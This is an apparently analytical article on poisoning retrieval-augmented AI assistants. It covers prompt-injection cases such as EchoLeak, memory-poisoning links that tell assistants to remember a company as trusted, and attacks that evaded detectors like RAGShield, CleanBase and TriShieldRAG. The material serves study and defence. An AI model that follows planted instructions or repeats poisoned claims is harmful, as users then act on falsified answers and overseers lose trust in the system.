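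Microsoft also states in its Copilot documentation that the system retrieves only files the user is allowed to open, and that administrators can restrict which SharePoint sites it searches. In a separate post, the company cites hidden instructions in a SharePoint file as an example of an attack and says that Copilot automatically blocks or ignores malicious content.

These defences target the part of ConfusedPilot that made it work, so the original attack has probably become harder. But Microsoft's 2025 account doesn't mention ConfusedPilot or report a test against it, and it says that Spotlighting and Prompt Shields reduce the likelihood of an attack but aren't guaranteed to stop one. Limiting retrieval to files that the user may open doesn't protect the sales director, because the saleswoman shared her report with him.

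The CorruptRAG tests showed that a detector can stop most planted instructions and still miss a false passage that contains no instructions and merely calls the correct answer outdated. Copilot tended to show both the forged and genuine versions, which defeated a plain forgery in 2024, but that forgery did not try to discredit the genuine report.

### Writing to someone's inbox

Some assistants search email as well as files, and anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to their inbox. The security company Aim Security exploited this in EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot. As Fortune (2025) explains, the attacker sends a harmless-looking email containing hidden instructions. Without the victim clicking on anything, Copilot reads the email in the background, searches internal files for sensitive data and conceals where the instructions came from.

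Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft struggled with critical Copilot vulnerability for months*, Microsoft took five months to fix it fully and said that no customers were affected. EchoLeak let attackers steal data rather than falsify answers, but falsifying answers would require the same kind of access. Strangers can, in effect, write to the knowledge base of an assistant that retrieves from an inbox, because they can send email to it.

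Microsoft's customers can now reduce outsiders' ability to feed text to Copilot by email. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a filter that stops injections before they reach the mailbox, and a rule that prevents Copilot from using external email, including messages that have already arrived. Neither feature covers a file that a colleague has saved in SharePoint.

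Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on Copilot's memory. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a chain of flaws that, among other things, let an attacker make lasting changes to what the assistant remembered. Microsoft has since fixed the flaws.

### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Attacks observed outside research are stronger evidence than any demonstration. The closest case is from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers reported on 10 February that companies were trying to influence AI assistants through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields including finance, health and legal services.

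These prompts targeted the memory of individual assistants through links, rather than poisoning a corpus through write access. Clicking the button opens the user's own assistant with a request already filled in. It asks for a summary of the page and adds an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves that instruction, it may favour the company in later conversations. The company never accesses the assistant's stored data directly, and the effect is limited to people who click.

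Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred. It also doesn't give the number of links it reviewed, so the 50 prompts don't show how common the practice is.

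All 31 companies in Microsoft's post were real businesses promoting themselves, and one sold security products. Microsoft compares planting instructions in customers' assistants to manipulating search rankings, and traces the practice to free tools, including a software package that supplies ready-made buttons for it. The cases are useful evidence about motive, because a company willing to do this might also publish pages designed for RAG systems to retrieve, which requires no click and is harder to distinguish from ordinary marketing. But the post doesn't show that any of the companies did so.

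Public records of these attacks can also be inaccurate. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents, refers to more than 50 companies, apparently confusing the number of prompts with the number of companies. Anyone who counts incidents from such a register without reading the original reports will repeat the error.

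Microsoft calls the practice widespread, but David Kasabji of the security company Conscia, quoted in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, says that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly. He says that researchers are still the main people demonstrating it, which gives organisations time to prepare. The two statements are compatible if by attackers he means criminals and spies, since Microsoft found only businesses advertising themselves. His assessment is one expert's opinion, and it concerns memory, not document collections.

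None of these cases shows that an attacker altered the corpus of a working RAG system. UpGuard's survey of exposed databases, Carlini and colleagues' study of expired domains and the Context7 flaw revealed weaknesses, but none provides evidence that an attacker used them to poison a corpus.

### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

A poisoning attack becomes public only if someone notices it, recognises it as an attack and reports it. Suppose that 20 companies had a poisoned document in their knowledge bases last year, and that each had a 2% chance of detecting it and making it public. The chance of no report at all would be

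$$(1 - 0.02)^{20} \approx 67\%$$

If each company had a 50% chance, the probability of the same silence would be about one in a million. The numbers are invented, but they show that silence is informative only if detection and disclosure are likely, and there are several reasons to think they aren't.

A successful attack looks much like an ordinary mistake, and Microsoft warns that Copilot's answers may be inaccurate. An employee who receives a wrong sales figure will probably blame the assistant, and routine quality checks are unlikely to include the targeted question.

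Conventional security tools may have nothing to detect. Kasabji points out that memory poisoning can succeed without malware, stolen credentials or a compromised account. The same is true when an employee saves a false document in a folder they are allowed to use. Software that inspects new documents can also fail. *TriShieldRAG* reports that one such screen missed all 500 poisoned documents once the attacker had changed their formatting.

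Evidence of poisoning may be gone before anyone becomes suspicious. Copilot's standard audit logs last up to 180 days, although customers can pay to keep them longer. Specialists quoted by IT Pro expect the effects of poisoned memories to appear weeks or months after the attack. If a false supplier rating influences a contract eight months after the attack, a company with standard logs may be unable to tell which answers relied on it.

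The record also depends on what counts as a security flaw. Microsoft treats a prompt injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user didn't intend. EchoLeak clearly qualified, but a wrong return period or sales figure might not, and could then be handled as a quality complaint and never be listed as a vulnerability.

The attempts that Microsoft found were unusually easy to detect. The links spelled out the instructions, including telltale words such as "remember", and passed through email that Microsoft's security software already scans. A false sentence in a private document store has none of these features. The best-documented cases may therefore be the easiest to detect rather than the most common or the most harmful.

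None of this is evidence that undetected attacks are happening. Criminals who can get into a company's files may prefer to steal them or demand a ransom, since a false answer is profitable only if someone acts on it. The lack of reported attacks is also stronger evidence against some kinds of attack than others. If a poisoned answer repeatedly sent payments to the wrong account, customers would complain and prompt an investigation. A campaign against Wikipedia would leave a public editing history, but one altered number in a company's shared folder could go unnoticed for years.

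## Can poisoned documents be kept out or found in the corpus?

An operator can defend the knowledge base before anyone asks a question, either by controlling what enters it or by searching it for poisoned documents. Researchers have paid little attention to either approach. Only 4 of the 56 defence papers that Xu and colleagues surveyed focus on the stored documents, although most of the attacks in the survey begin there. Two of those four trace a false answer back to the passage that caused it, so they help only after someone has noticed that the answer is false.

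### Six controls and the attackers they miss

Most available controls come from ordinary information security. Suppose an attacker wants to change the return period on a company's wiki from 30 days to 10.

| Control | Who it stops | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Least-privilege write permissions: each account can change only what its owner's job requires | An employee in another department, or a thief with that employee's password | The editor of the returns page, or a thief with the editor's password |
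| Review before publication: a second person approves each change | One dishonest editor, or a thief with one editor's password | A writer whose false claim convinces the reviewer, or an administrator who writes to the index directly |
| Separate corpora for trusted and less trusted text | Someone who can write only to the shared staff folder | Anyone who can write to the trusted corpus |
| Pinned versions: the system accepts a document only if its hash matches an approved copy | Someone who alters the page after its approval | Someone who altered it before its approval |
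| Signed documents | An outsider without the publisher's key | A compromised publisher, or an authorised insider |
| Provenance records: a list of where each document came from and who changed it | Nobody directly, though the records may deter an insider who fears discovery | An attacker whom nobody suspects, or one who can edit the records |

Restricting permissions takes little effort, but it is easy to grant too many. A chatbot only needs to read its index. If its database key also allows writing, anyone who steals the key can plant documents. Employees who contribute documents usually need to add text but not delete other people's. If they can't delete a genuine page, it can still be retrieved alongside or instead of a false one. An operator can also limit each connector to its own part of the knowledge base. A compromised laptop manufacturer could then falsify its own warranty terms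 but not overwrite the shop's returns policy.

A reviewer can catch a false claim only if they know the truth or look it up. Edits are easier to review than new documents because software can show the reviewer what changed, such as a number going from 30 to 10. The reviewer also needs to see any hidden text that the parser would extract. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, part of a security community's list of the main risks in language-model applications, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV as white text on a white background. It recommends extraction tools that ignore formatting and detect hidden content.

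Separating corpora doesn't help if the system then ranks all their documents together by similarity. It could instead search the trusted corpus first, and the other only when the trusted one has no answer. An attacker would then do better to target questions that the trusted corpus doesn't cover, such as how to fix a fault in a product released last week.

Pinning suits documents that rarely change, such as a law or a product manual. A price list that changes every week needs a new approval every week, and a reviewer who approves changes out of habit gives little protection. Signatures avoid these repeated approvals, but the operator then relies entirely on the publisher.

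Provenance records are most useful for cleaning up after an operator has found a false page, because they can show what else the same account added and which version to restore. But each record covers a whole document, and an attacker can hide a false entry inside an ordinary one. MITRE's *False RAG Entry Injection* describes text within an entry that the language model mistakes for a separate search result. This text gets past data-monitoring tools, and the operator can't delete it directly because it has no entry of its own.

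### What official guidance asks for

OWASP's advice covers most of these controls in general terms. OWASP tells operators to "accept data only from trusted and verified sources", audit the knowledge base regularly, review data when combining sources, and divide the vector database between groups of users. But its example of poor access control is one group's data appearing in another group's results, which concerns who can read documents rather than who can write them. It also asks for detailed logs of retrieval that nobody can alter, but doesn't mention a log of who added or changed each document. After an attack, an operator would need the retrieval log to find which answers used the false page, and the log of changes to find who wrote it.

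OWASP also names insiders as a source of poisoned data. Accepting only trusted sources doesn't help against them, because the organisation already trusts them.

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, catalogues attackers' methods in its ATLAS database. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* describes the basic attack as placing manipulated documents where a system will index them. According to MITRE's *Retrieval Content Crafting*, attackers can get their text into a system's database by breaking in or by abusing the ingestion process. Permissions and logins guard against break-ins, but the documents themselves also need to be checked to guard against abuse of ingestion.

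Attackers also have to learn which sources a system uses. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* notes that they can read the system's public documentation or check its answers for references to sources. An operator could leave out the references, but users need them to check the answers. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists vector databases among the systems intruders may move to once inside a network, so a database that isn't exposed to the internet still needs a login.

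These entries describe attacks. MITRE keeps a separate catalogue of defences, D3FEND, but its page on RAG poisoning doesn't yet link the technique to any countermeasures.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI has a category for control of resources, which draws attention to who can change the sources. NIST also publishes SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls for information systems. Patil applies it to RAG and reads its control on managing changes (CM-3) as requiring fresh approval for every modification to the corpus. This is Patil's interpretation, not NIST's. It deals with insiders better than a list of trusted sources, because even a trusted employee's edit would need someone else's approval.

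### RAGShield: supply-chain checks for government documents

Patil's RAGShield, from April 2026, combines several of these controls. Patil designed it for US government chatbots, where a wrong figure for a tax deduction could cost someone money. It has five layers:

1. When a document arrives, the system checks its hash and signature and looks for hidden text.
2. When a question arrives, the retriever gives more weight to documents from trusted sources.
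3. The system compares each new document with the existing corpus. It flags documents that contradict an authoritative source, make claims that no other source supports or contain numbers that differ from established ones.
4. The response cites the origin of its sources, and the system limits the personal data it contains.
5. An audit trail links each question to its response, and staff review flagged responses.

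The main test used 500 passages and 200 questions from Natural Questions, with five types of attacker. The table gives attack success rates for four of them, and the results for the fifth followed the same pattern as the forger's. The last column is for RobustRAG, a defence that acts after retrieval.

| Attacker | No defence | Layer 1 alone | Layer 3 alone | RAGShield | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
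| Outsider | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Forger | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with a valid key | 8% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacker with valid credentials who knows the defence and plants supporting documents | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Signature checks failed only against attackers with valid credentials, but layer 3 alone stopped every attack in the table. The experiment therefore doesn't show that supply-chain verification, the idea behind RAGShield, adds protection beyond comparing documents with one another.

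It was also an easy test, because the attacks succeeded only 8% to 13% of the time without any defence, far less often than PoisonedRAG did in Zou and colleagues' tests. No attacks by insiders or adaptive attackers succeeded against either RAGShield or RobustRAG, so the results don't support Patil's conclusion that RAGShield did better against them. RobustRAG did worse only against the outsider, by one question out of 200, and Patil tested a simplified reconstruction of it.

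Patil designed a sixth attack to find RAGShield's weak point. An insider changed one number in each of 20 documents already in the corpus, for example from 1788 to 1789. RAGShield failed to detect these changes, and the attack succeeded on 17.5% of the questions, a higher rate than any of the planted documents achieved with no defence. Layer 3 checks new documents against the existing ones, so the altered pages became part of its standard for comparison.

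Poison that was in the corpus before RAGShield was installed caused a similar problem. No attacks succeeded when up to 2% of the starting corpus was poisoned, but 5.7% did at 5%, and 12.9% did at 10% or more. Patil proposes pinning the hash of every document when the system starts and requiring new approval for later changes. Pinning would expose the edit from 1788 to 1789, but it would also preserve any page that was false at the start.

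RAGShield also needs publishers to sign their documents, but most government documents are unsigned. The Government Publishing Office signs the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Patil thinks extending this to other agencies requires investment rather than research.

### Checking the numbers themselves

In a revised version of the paper, Patil examines why the single-number edits were so hard to detect. Changing a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the old and new passages with a cosine similarity of 0.9998. A detector that flags differences of 0.05 or more would have caught none of 174 such changes. A $50,000 change moved the embedding no further than a $1 change. Detectors that look for unusual embeddings are therefore poorly suited to catching single-number edits.

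The revised RAGShield extracts each amount or percentage, identifies what it refers to and compares it with the same figure in other sources. Patil made 430 alterations to figures from 2,742 passages in five publications of the US Internal Revenue Service. The system detected all of them, whereas a check based on embeddings missed about 82%.

That perfect score is partly due to how Patil built the system. An early version could identify what 40.5% of the figures referred to. Patil studied the failures, improved the method and expanded the set of patterns to 120, which raised the share to 99.8% on the same passages. The attacks also came from those passages, so the result doesn't show how the system would perform on documents from another agency.

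An attacker who knows how the revised version works can often evade it. Across seven methods of evasion, detection fell to 69.1%. All the successful evasions used figures that the system failed to extract, such as numbers written out in words. These figures may also be less likely to reach the final answer, since the model has to convert them.

The test for false alarms was too easy to be informative. It used 100 Wikipedia passages that contained no government figures, so the method had nothing to compare. Operators need to know how often legitimate new tax rates would trigger false alarms, and only eight tests dealt with changes over time. The method also needs a second source. If only one page states a 24-month warranty and an attacker changes it to "6 months", no other page contradicts the new figure.

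Patil's results support the limited conclusions that signatures keep out documents from people without a valid key, and that comparing figures directly catches changes that barely affect the embeddings. They don't justify expecting a 0% attack success rate in a real agency's system, which might hold millions of documents.

### CleanBase: looking for groups of similar documents

CleanBase, which Jin and colleagues presented in May 2026, searches for poisoned passages already in the knowledge base. It relies on the fact that attacks such as PoisonedRAG plant several passages per question. These passages all resemble the same question and support the same false answer, so they are unusually similar to one another.

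The method has three steps. It first links each document to the ten others with the most similar embeddings. It then removes every link with a similarity of

$$\tau = \mu + z\sigma$$

or less, where $\mu$ is the average similarity of a random half of the links, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, and $z$ is 2.5 by default. Finally, it looks for cliques, which are groups of at least three documents that are all linked to one another, and flags every document in them.

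Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.08. The threshold is then 0.60 + 2.5 × 0.08 = 0.80. Three planted passages with similarities of 0.85, 0.87 and 0.90 to one another form a clique, so CleanBase flags all three. The genuine returns page and a paragraph in the staff handbook might have a similarity of 0.82, but CleanBase wouldn't flag them because it doesn't count a pair as a clique. Without the threshold, CleanBase flagged 99.5% of the genuine documents in Natural Questions.

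Jin and colleagues tested six collections. These are the results for the four largest, with five PoisonedRAG passages planted for each of 100 questions. FEVER is a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia, and FiQA contains financial texts.

| Collection | Genuine documents | Genuine documents flagged | Planted passages missed, black-box retriever | Planted passages missed, white-box retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
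| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1.8% | 9.6% | 72.6% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 4.0% | 1.0% | 23.8% |
| FEVER | 5,416,568 | 3.4% | 13.0% | 66.0% |
| FiQA | 57,638 | 0.8% | 4.4% | 38.2% |

Removing the flagged documents reduced the black-box attack's success rate from 97% to 6% on HotpotQA and from 88% to 12% on Natural Questions. The white-box attack's success rate on Natural Questions fell only from 91% to 73%. This attack adjusts each passage separately to match the question, which leaves the passages less similar to one another.

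Detectors that examine one document at a time did worse overall. PromptGuard flagged an average of 27.9% of genuine documents across the six collections. DataSentinel flagged only 0.4%, but it missed 98.4% of the black-box PoisonedRAG passages, most likely because it looks for instructions and those passages contain false claims.

CleanBase's performance depends heavily on the embedding model. On Natural Questions, it missed 9.6% of the black-box passages with the default model, 41.6% with the original Contriever and 92.6% with ANCE. An operator without examples of the poison would find it hard to choose a model.

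### Can it catch a single well-written document?

CleanBase can't catch a single planted document, except by accident, because a clique needs at least three documents. When Jin and colleagues limited the attacker to one or two passages per question on FiQA, CleanBase didn't reduce the attack success rate at all. They point out that using fewer passages also weakens the attack, since the black-box attack's success rate fell from 42% with five passages to 29% with two.

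Evading CleanBase may be much less of a burden for attackers using CorruptRAG, AuthChain, ToxicRAG or InceptionRAG, which need only one or two passages per question, fewer than CleanBase's minimum. Jin and colleagues didn't test any of these attacks. CleanBase also misses an insider's edits to the genuine returns page.

An attacker who wants to plant more passages can make them less alike. When a language model rewrote the black-box passages to differ from one another, CleanBase missed an average of 20.3% of them. When attackers who knew the retriever and the detector optimised the passages to be dissimilar, CleanBase missed 96.1%. On Natural Questions, this optimised attack succeeded 60% of the time without CleanBase and 57% with it. The extra constraint weakened the attack, as the ordinary white-box version had succeeded 90% of the time in the same test.

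Jin and colleagues also derive upper limits on both kinds of error. The limits depend on how similar the planted documents are, which the attacker decides, and the limit on missed documents assumes at least three planted documents per target. They therefore describe when CleanBase should work but, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, don't guarantee protection.

### When 1.8% means 48,000 documents

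A false-positive rate of 1.8% sounds low, but nearly all of a large corpus is genuine. If $G$ is the number of genuine documents and $B$ the number of poisoned ones, the share of flagged documents that are actually poisoned is

$$\frac{B(1 - \text{FNR})}{B(1 - \text{FNR}) + G \times \text{FPR}}$$

where FNR is the share of poisoned documents that the detector misses, and FPR is the share of genuine documents that it flags.

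In the Natural Questions test, CleanBase flagged 452 of the attacker's 500 planted passages (90.4%), but it also flagged about 48,270 of the 2,681,468 genuine documents (1.8%). Fewer than 1 in 100 of the flagged documents were therefore poisoned. At two minutes per document, a person would need about 1,620 hours to check them all, or 40 weeks of full-time work.

The test also had 100 target questions. An attacker targeting only one question would plant five passages, and CleanBase would find four or five of them. The reviewer would then have to read more than 10,000 genuine documents for each poisoned one. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.00017%, which is too low for small tests to establish. RAGShield produced no false alarms in its main test, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate extends to about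 2%, which is no better than CleanBase's rate.

Jin and colleagues avoid the review by deleting everything that CleanBase flags. This did little harm to retrieval in their tests. The retriever found at least one correct document for 81.0% of 500 ordinary HotpotQA questions before the deletion and 80.2% after it, and the share didn't change on Natural Questions. They explain that these collections repeat much of their information, so another document can usually supply the answer.

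They also wrote questions about genuine documents that the detectors wrongly flagged. The retriever found the right document for 93.8% of these questions before cleaning and 85.0% after CleanBase removed the documents it had flagged. This drop probably understates the effect on questions about documents that CleanBase removed, because most of the sampled documents were probably ones it had left in place. The sample combined false alarms from three detectors, and on Natural Questions PromptGuard flagged about 20 times as many genuine documents as CleanBase did.

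Automatic deletion would be riskier on a company wiki. Regional versions of a returns policy, or manuals for successive laptop models, may be similar enough to form cliques, and there may be no other copy of the information. An attacker who can add documents but not delete them could also exploit automatic deletion by adding two near-copies of the genuine returns page. The three pages would form a clique, and the operator's software would delete them all. Jin and colleagues didn't test this attack, but it follows from how the method works. Moving flagged documents to a holding area would at least let the operator restore them.

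Checking documents as they arrive is more manageable than reviewing a whole corpus. If a knowledge base receives 1,000 new documents a day and the false-positive rate stays at 1.8%, a reviewer has 18 false alarms a day, or 36 minutes of work at two minutes each. The scan is fast, and CleanBase took about a minute to scan FiQA's 57,638 documents. The scan would still have to compare each new document with the whole corpus, because an attacker could plant one passage a week, and the passages wouldn't form a clique until the third arrived.

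## Can a system answer correctly while poisoned documents remain?

No check on documents catches everything, and an insider's edit to a genuine page may show no detectable sign of tampering. Some defences therefore try to stop poisoned text from determining the answer even after it reaches the top-k results. Most of these defences need extra computation, and some make the system refuse questions it could have answered.

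### One vote for each passage

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers, for instance by a vote. A CorruptRAG passage normally works through a claim that the other documents are outdated. In RobustRAG the model reads that passage alone, so the passage should affect only one of the answers being combined.

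Suppose a shop's chatbot retrieves ten passages about returns. Four give the true period of 30 days, and the other six don't answer the question, so the model abstains on them. An attacker plants passages that give 10 days, and each one pushes an unhelpful passage out of the top ten:

| Planted passages | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 10 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Correct |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Correct |
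| 4 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | False |

The attacker wins the vote with five of the top ten passages, because only passages that answer the question count. If the planted passages pushed out correct ones, fewer would be needed to make the vote fail, since two would leave a tie at two votes each.

A guarantee has to allow for that worst case. Let $c$ be the number of votes for the true answer before the attack, $w$ the number for the most popular wrong answer, and $m$ the number of planted passages in the top ten. If every planted passage replaces a correct one and votes for that wrong answer, the true answer still wins only when

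$$c - m > w + m, \quad \text{or} \quad m < \frac{c - w}{2}$$

With four correct votes and no wrong ones, a simple vote is certain to return the correct answer despite one planted passage, and might do so despite three. This guarantee holds whatever the planted passage says, but only if the attacker controls no more than $m$ of the retrieved passages and enough genuine passages state the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that most Natural Questions queries had fewer than three supporting texts in the top five. With only two correct votes, the formula doesn't guarantee a correct answer against even one planted passage.

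Processing each retrieved record in isolation and then taking a vote would fail in most of AgentPoison's tests, because every retrieved record was planted and the vote would be unanimous for the attacker.

Tests against newer attacks give mixed results. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted one Confundo-style document for each question and retrieved ten documents. Across five datasets, RobustRAG reduced the average attack success rate from 27.5% to 14.3%. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it reduced the rate only from 62% to 44%. The RobustRAG answers printed in the paper refer to two groups of passages rather than ten separate ones, so one planted passage could affect half of the votes. With ten separate passages, one planted passage should rarely win a vote.

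Answering from each passage separately also takes more computation, since ten passages require ten calls to the model before the system can combine the answers. Accuracy should fall on questions that need several linked facts. If one passage names the film that won a prize and another names the film's director, neither passage alone is enough to identify who directed the prizewinning film.

### Removing texts that look wrong

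*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGuard, which filters the retrieved texts before the model reads them. RAGuard retrieves 15 texts instead of 5, removes the suspicious ones and passes the best five that remain to the model. Retrieving more texts is meant to bring in more genuine ones to replace the poisoned ones.

Two of its three tests use perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text. For a text $R$ made of words $r_1, r_2, \dots$, Cheng and colleagues calculate

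$$f(R) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i} \log p(r_i \mid r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives each word after the ones before it. RAGuard splits every text in two and looks at the difference between the halves and at the higher of the two scores. This suits the white-box version of PoisonedRAG, which joins an altered question to a fluent false statement. The remaining test looks for texts that are too similar to the question. RAGuard takes its limits from 1,000 random texts in the knowledge base and flags the most extreme 2.5% at each end of the difference, and the highest 2.5% on the other two measures.

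In tests with five white-box PoisonedRAG passages per question, RAGuard missed 3.8% of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions, 7.6% on MS-MARCO and 5.9% on HotpotQA. It wrongly removed 2.8%, 3.9% and 9.9% of the genuine texts, respectively. GPT-3.5 then answered at least 97% of the questions correctly on all three datasets. RAGuard added little running time.

Those accuracy figures look too good. Cheng and colleagues report 100% correct answers on Natural Questions without an attack, while Zou and colleagues' system answered 70% of the same target questions correctly, though with a different model. The similarity test as Cheng and colleagues describe it would also flag nearly everything, because the top 15 texts out of 2.7 million should almost always be closer to the question than 97.5% of a random sample. But it flagged only about 5% of genuine texts when used alone, which suggests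 that the real threshold was different.

RAGuard also comes with a theorem that adds little. It assumes that the model answers correctly whenever more than half of the final texts are genuine, and gives a minimum accuracy of

$$1 - e^{-ck}, \quad c = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - p\right)^2 p$$

where $p$ is the chance that a retrieved text is poisoned and survives the filters. The largest possible value of $c$ is about 0.006, at $p = 1/6$. With five texts, the theorem therefore never guarantees more than about 3% accuracy. It also derives $p$ from the share of poison in the whole knowledge base, which can be two in a million when the share in the top five is 100%.

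Cheng and colleagues tested RAGuard against two attackers who adapted to it, one using GPT-4 to paraphrase the poisoned passages and the other using people to rewrite them. RAGuard missed fewer than 8% of the passages. But the paper doesn't describe either attacker checking drafts against RAGuard's limits, which anyone with a copy of GPT-2 could attempt. The passages that people rewrote were easier to catch than the originals, so this was a weak test of evasion. Cheng and colleagues didn't test CorruptRAG or AuthChain, whose passages are fluent throughout. As *TriShieldRAG* notes, Zou and colleagues had already found that perplexity over the whole text separated poisoned from genuine text worse than chance, because language models write fluently.

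### Watching the model instead of the text

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of poisoning in the language model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as the model processes a prompt. It records the activations for the prompt's last token, just before the answer begins, and uses them to classify the coming answer as correct or poisoned.

The classifier first needs examples of both kinds. Tan and colleagues attacked their own RAG systems using three known methods, including PoisonedRAG, and saved the activations. They then trained a network on groups of three examples, with the objective

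$$L = \max\big(d(x_a, x_p) - d(x_a, x_n) + \text{margin},\; 0\big)$$

Here $x_a$ and $x_p$ are two examples of the same kind, $x_n$ is one of the other kind, and $d$ is the distance between two examples after the network has processed them. Training pulls examples of the same kind together and pushes different kinds apart. RevPRAG gives each new answer the label of the nearest of 100 stored examples.

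The classifier detected 97% to 99% of poisoned answers on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, across five models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. On Natural Questions, it wrongly flagged 0.6% to 1.9% of correct answers. It doesn't change the answers, so an operator who blocks a flagged answer still has to find the right one another way.

RevPRAG needs white-box access to the language model, which rules out models available to the operator only through an API. Its two categories also leave out ordinary mistakes, where the model gives a wrong answer that no attacker chose. The activations might reflect a conflict between the retrieved text and what the model learned in training, rather than poisoning itself, in which case a genuine change of policy could look like an attack. *TriShieldRAG* points out that nobody has evaluated RevPRAG against an attacker who adapts to the property it detects.

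### Keeping raw text away from the final answer

A model can detect a contradiction between its sources and still repeat the false claim. When Yu and colleagues instructed a DeepSeek model to check for contradictions and ignore suspicious information, the attack success rate fell only from 34% to 24%. Sometimes the model's reasoning identified the contradiction, but the model still endorsed the false claim.

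Cordon-MAS, their alternative, divides the work among four agents so that the one writing the answer never reads a retrieved document:

1. The extractor reads the documents and turns them into short claims on structured cards, such as "returns, period, 10 days", with the source attached.
2. The auditor compares the claims and rejects risky ones.
3. The gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.
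4. The synthesiser writes the answer from the approved claims.

The cards leave out forged endorsements and most persuasive wording, but a false number remains false on a card. The auditor therefore calculates a risk score for each claim:

$$R = I \times (1 - S)$$

$I$ measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed. $S$ is the share of claims on the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The auditor rejects any claim with a score above 0.65. If a lone planted passage reads "10 days" and has an influence of 0.9, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.9, and the auditor rejects it. If three of the four other claims agree with it, the score falls to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225. A true statement with the same influence that appears on only one page also scores 0.9, so the auditor would reject a returns policy that the company had published only once.

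In the main test, the average attack success rate was 2.1% against Cordon-MAS and 14.3% against RobustRAG. Cordon-MAS's result on SciFact was unstable, though, at 2.0% in the main sample of 50 questions and 26.5% in a different sample of 100.

The main drawback of Cordon-MAS is that it refuses many questions. Without any attack, it answered 60% of questions on average, ranging from 79% on MS-MARCO to 40% on HotpotQA, where it answered fewer because the extractor handles each document separately. Out of 100 clean questions, it gave about 49 correct answers, 11 wrong ones and 40 refusals, while the undefended system gave about 53 correct answers and 47 wrong ones. The refusals might be more acceptable to a hospital than to a shop with impatient customers. Cordon-MAS also took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much to run.

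Yu and colleagues designed three attacks against their own system and measured how often the false claim passed every check. Planting plausible single claims worked 16.7% of the time, planting contradictions to disrupt the gate 32.7%, and planting several documents that supported one another 63.3%. The auditor treats agreement between sources as evidence, so an attacker who can write several sources can fake that agreement. A later version of the auditor also checked whether a claim was plausible given the model's knowledge. On SciFact, this lowered the success rate of the mutually supporting documents from 46.9% to 26.5%. This check is less useful for a company's returns policy, which probably wasn't in the model's training data.

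### When three layers share one weakness

An operator might hope that several imperfect defences would cover one another's gaps. *TriShieldRAG* tested this idea and reports that its own system failed.

The first layer scores each document for repetitive text, suspicious patterns and unusual embeddings. The next layer ranks the documents by

$$0.45 \times \text{provenance} + 0.35 \times \text{consistency} + 0.20 \times \text{relevance}$$

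where consistency is the share of a document's words that also appear in the other retrieved documents. Finally, three language models (Claude, Mistral Small and Llama 3.2) answer the question, and at least two have to agree. If they don't, the system drops the least trusted third of the documents, retrieves again and repeats the vote. A question can therefore require six model calls instead of one.

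The adaptive attacker used PoisonedRAG's false statements unchanged but left out the copied question and gave each document an ordinary title. These are the attack success rates with five planted documents per question:

| | Natural Questions, original attack | Natural Questions, adaptive | HotpotQA, original attack | HotpotQA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 79% | 56% | 89% | 86% |
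| All three layers | 1% | 62% | 10% | 85% |

Nearly all of the protection had come from the first layer. Every original document scored exactly 0.5, the threshold for blocking, solely because it contained the question. Leaving the question out reduced that indicator to zero. The attack then succeeded somewhat less often on Natural Questions but almost as often on HotpotQA, where Zou and colleagues had also found that a plain false statement was enough.

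Once the first layer failed, the others favoured the planted documents. Planted documents that make the same claim share many words, so they looked more consistent than genuine ones. *TriShieldRAG* predicted that this would happen only when planted documents made up more than half of the retrieved set. The measured threshold was 21% on Natural Questions, 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS-MARCO. The experiment even labelled the injected documents as poisoned, which lowered their provenance score and gave the defence help that no real attacker would provide.

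Using models from three companies didn't make their errors independent, because all three read the same documents. The next table shows Natural Questions results for the adaptive attack, with a fixed number of planted documents. Agreement is the average share of the panel that gave the most common answer.

| Planted documents among five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's answer | 2% | 13% | 42% | 60% | 81% | 99% |
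| Agreement | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

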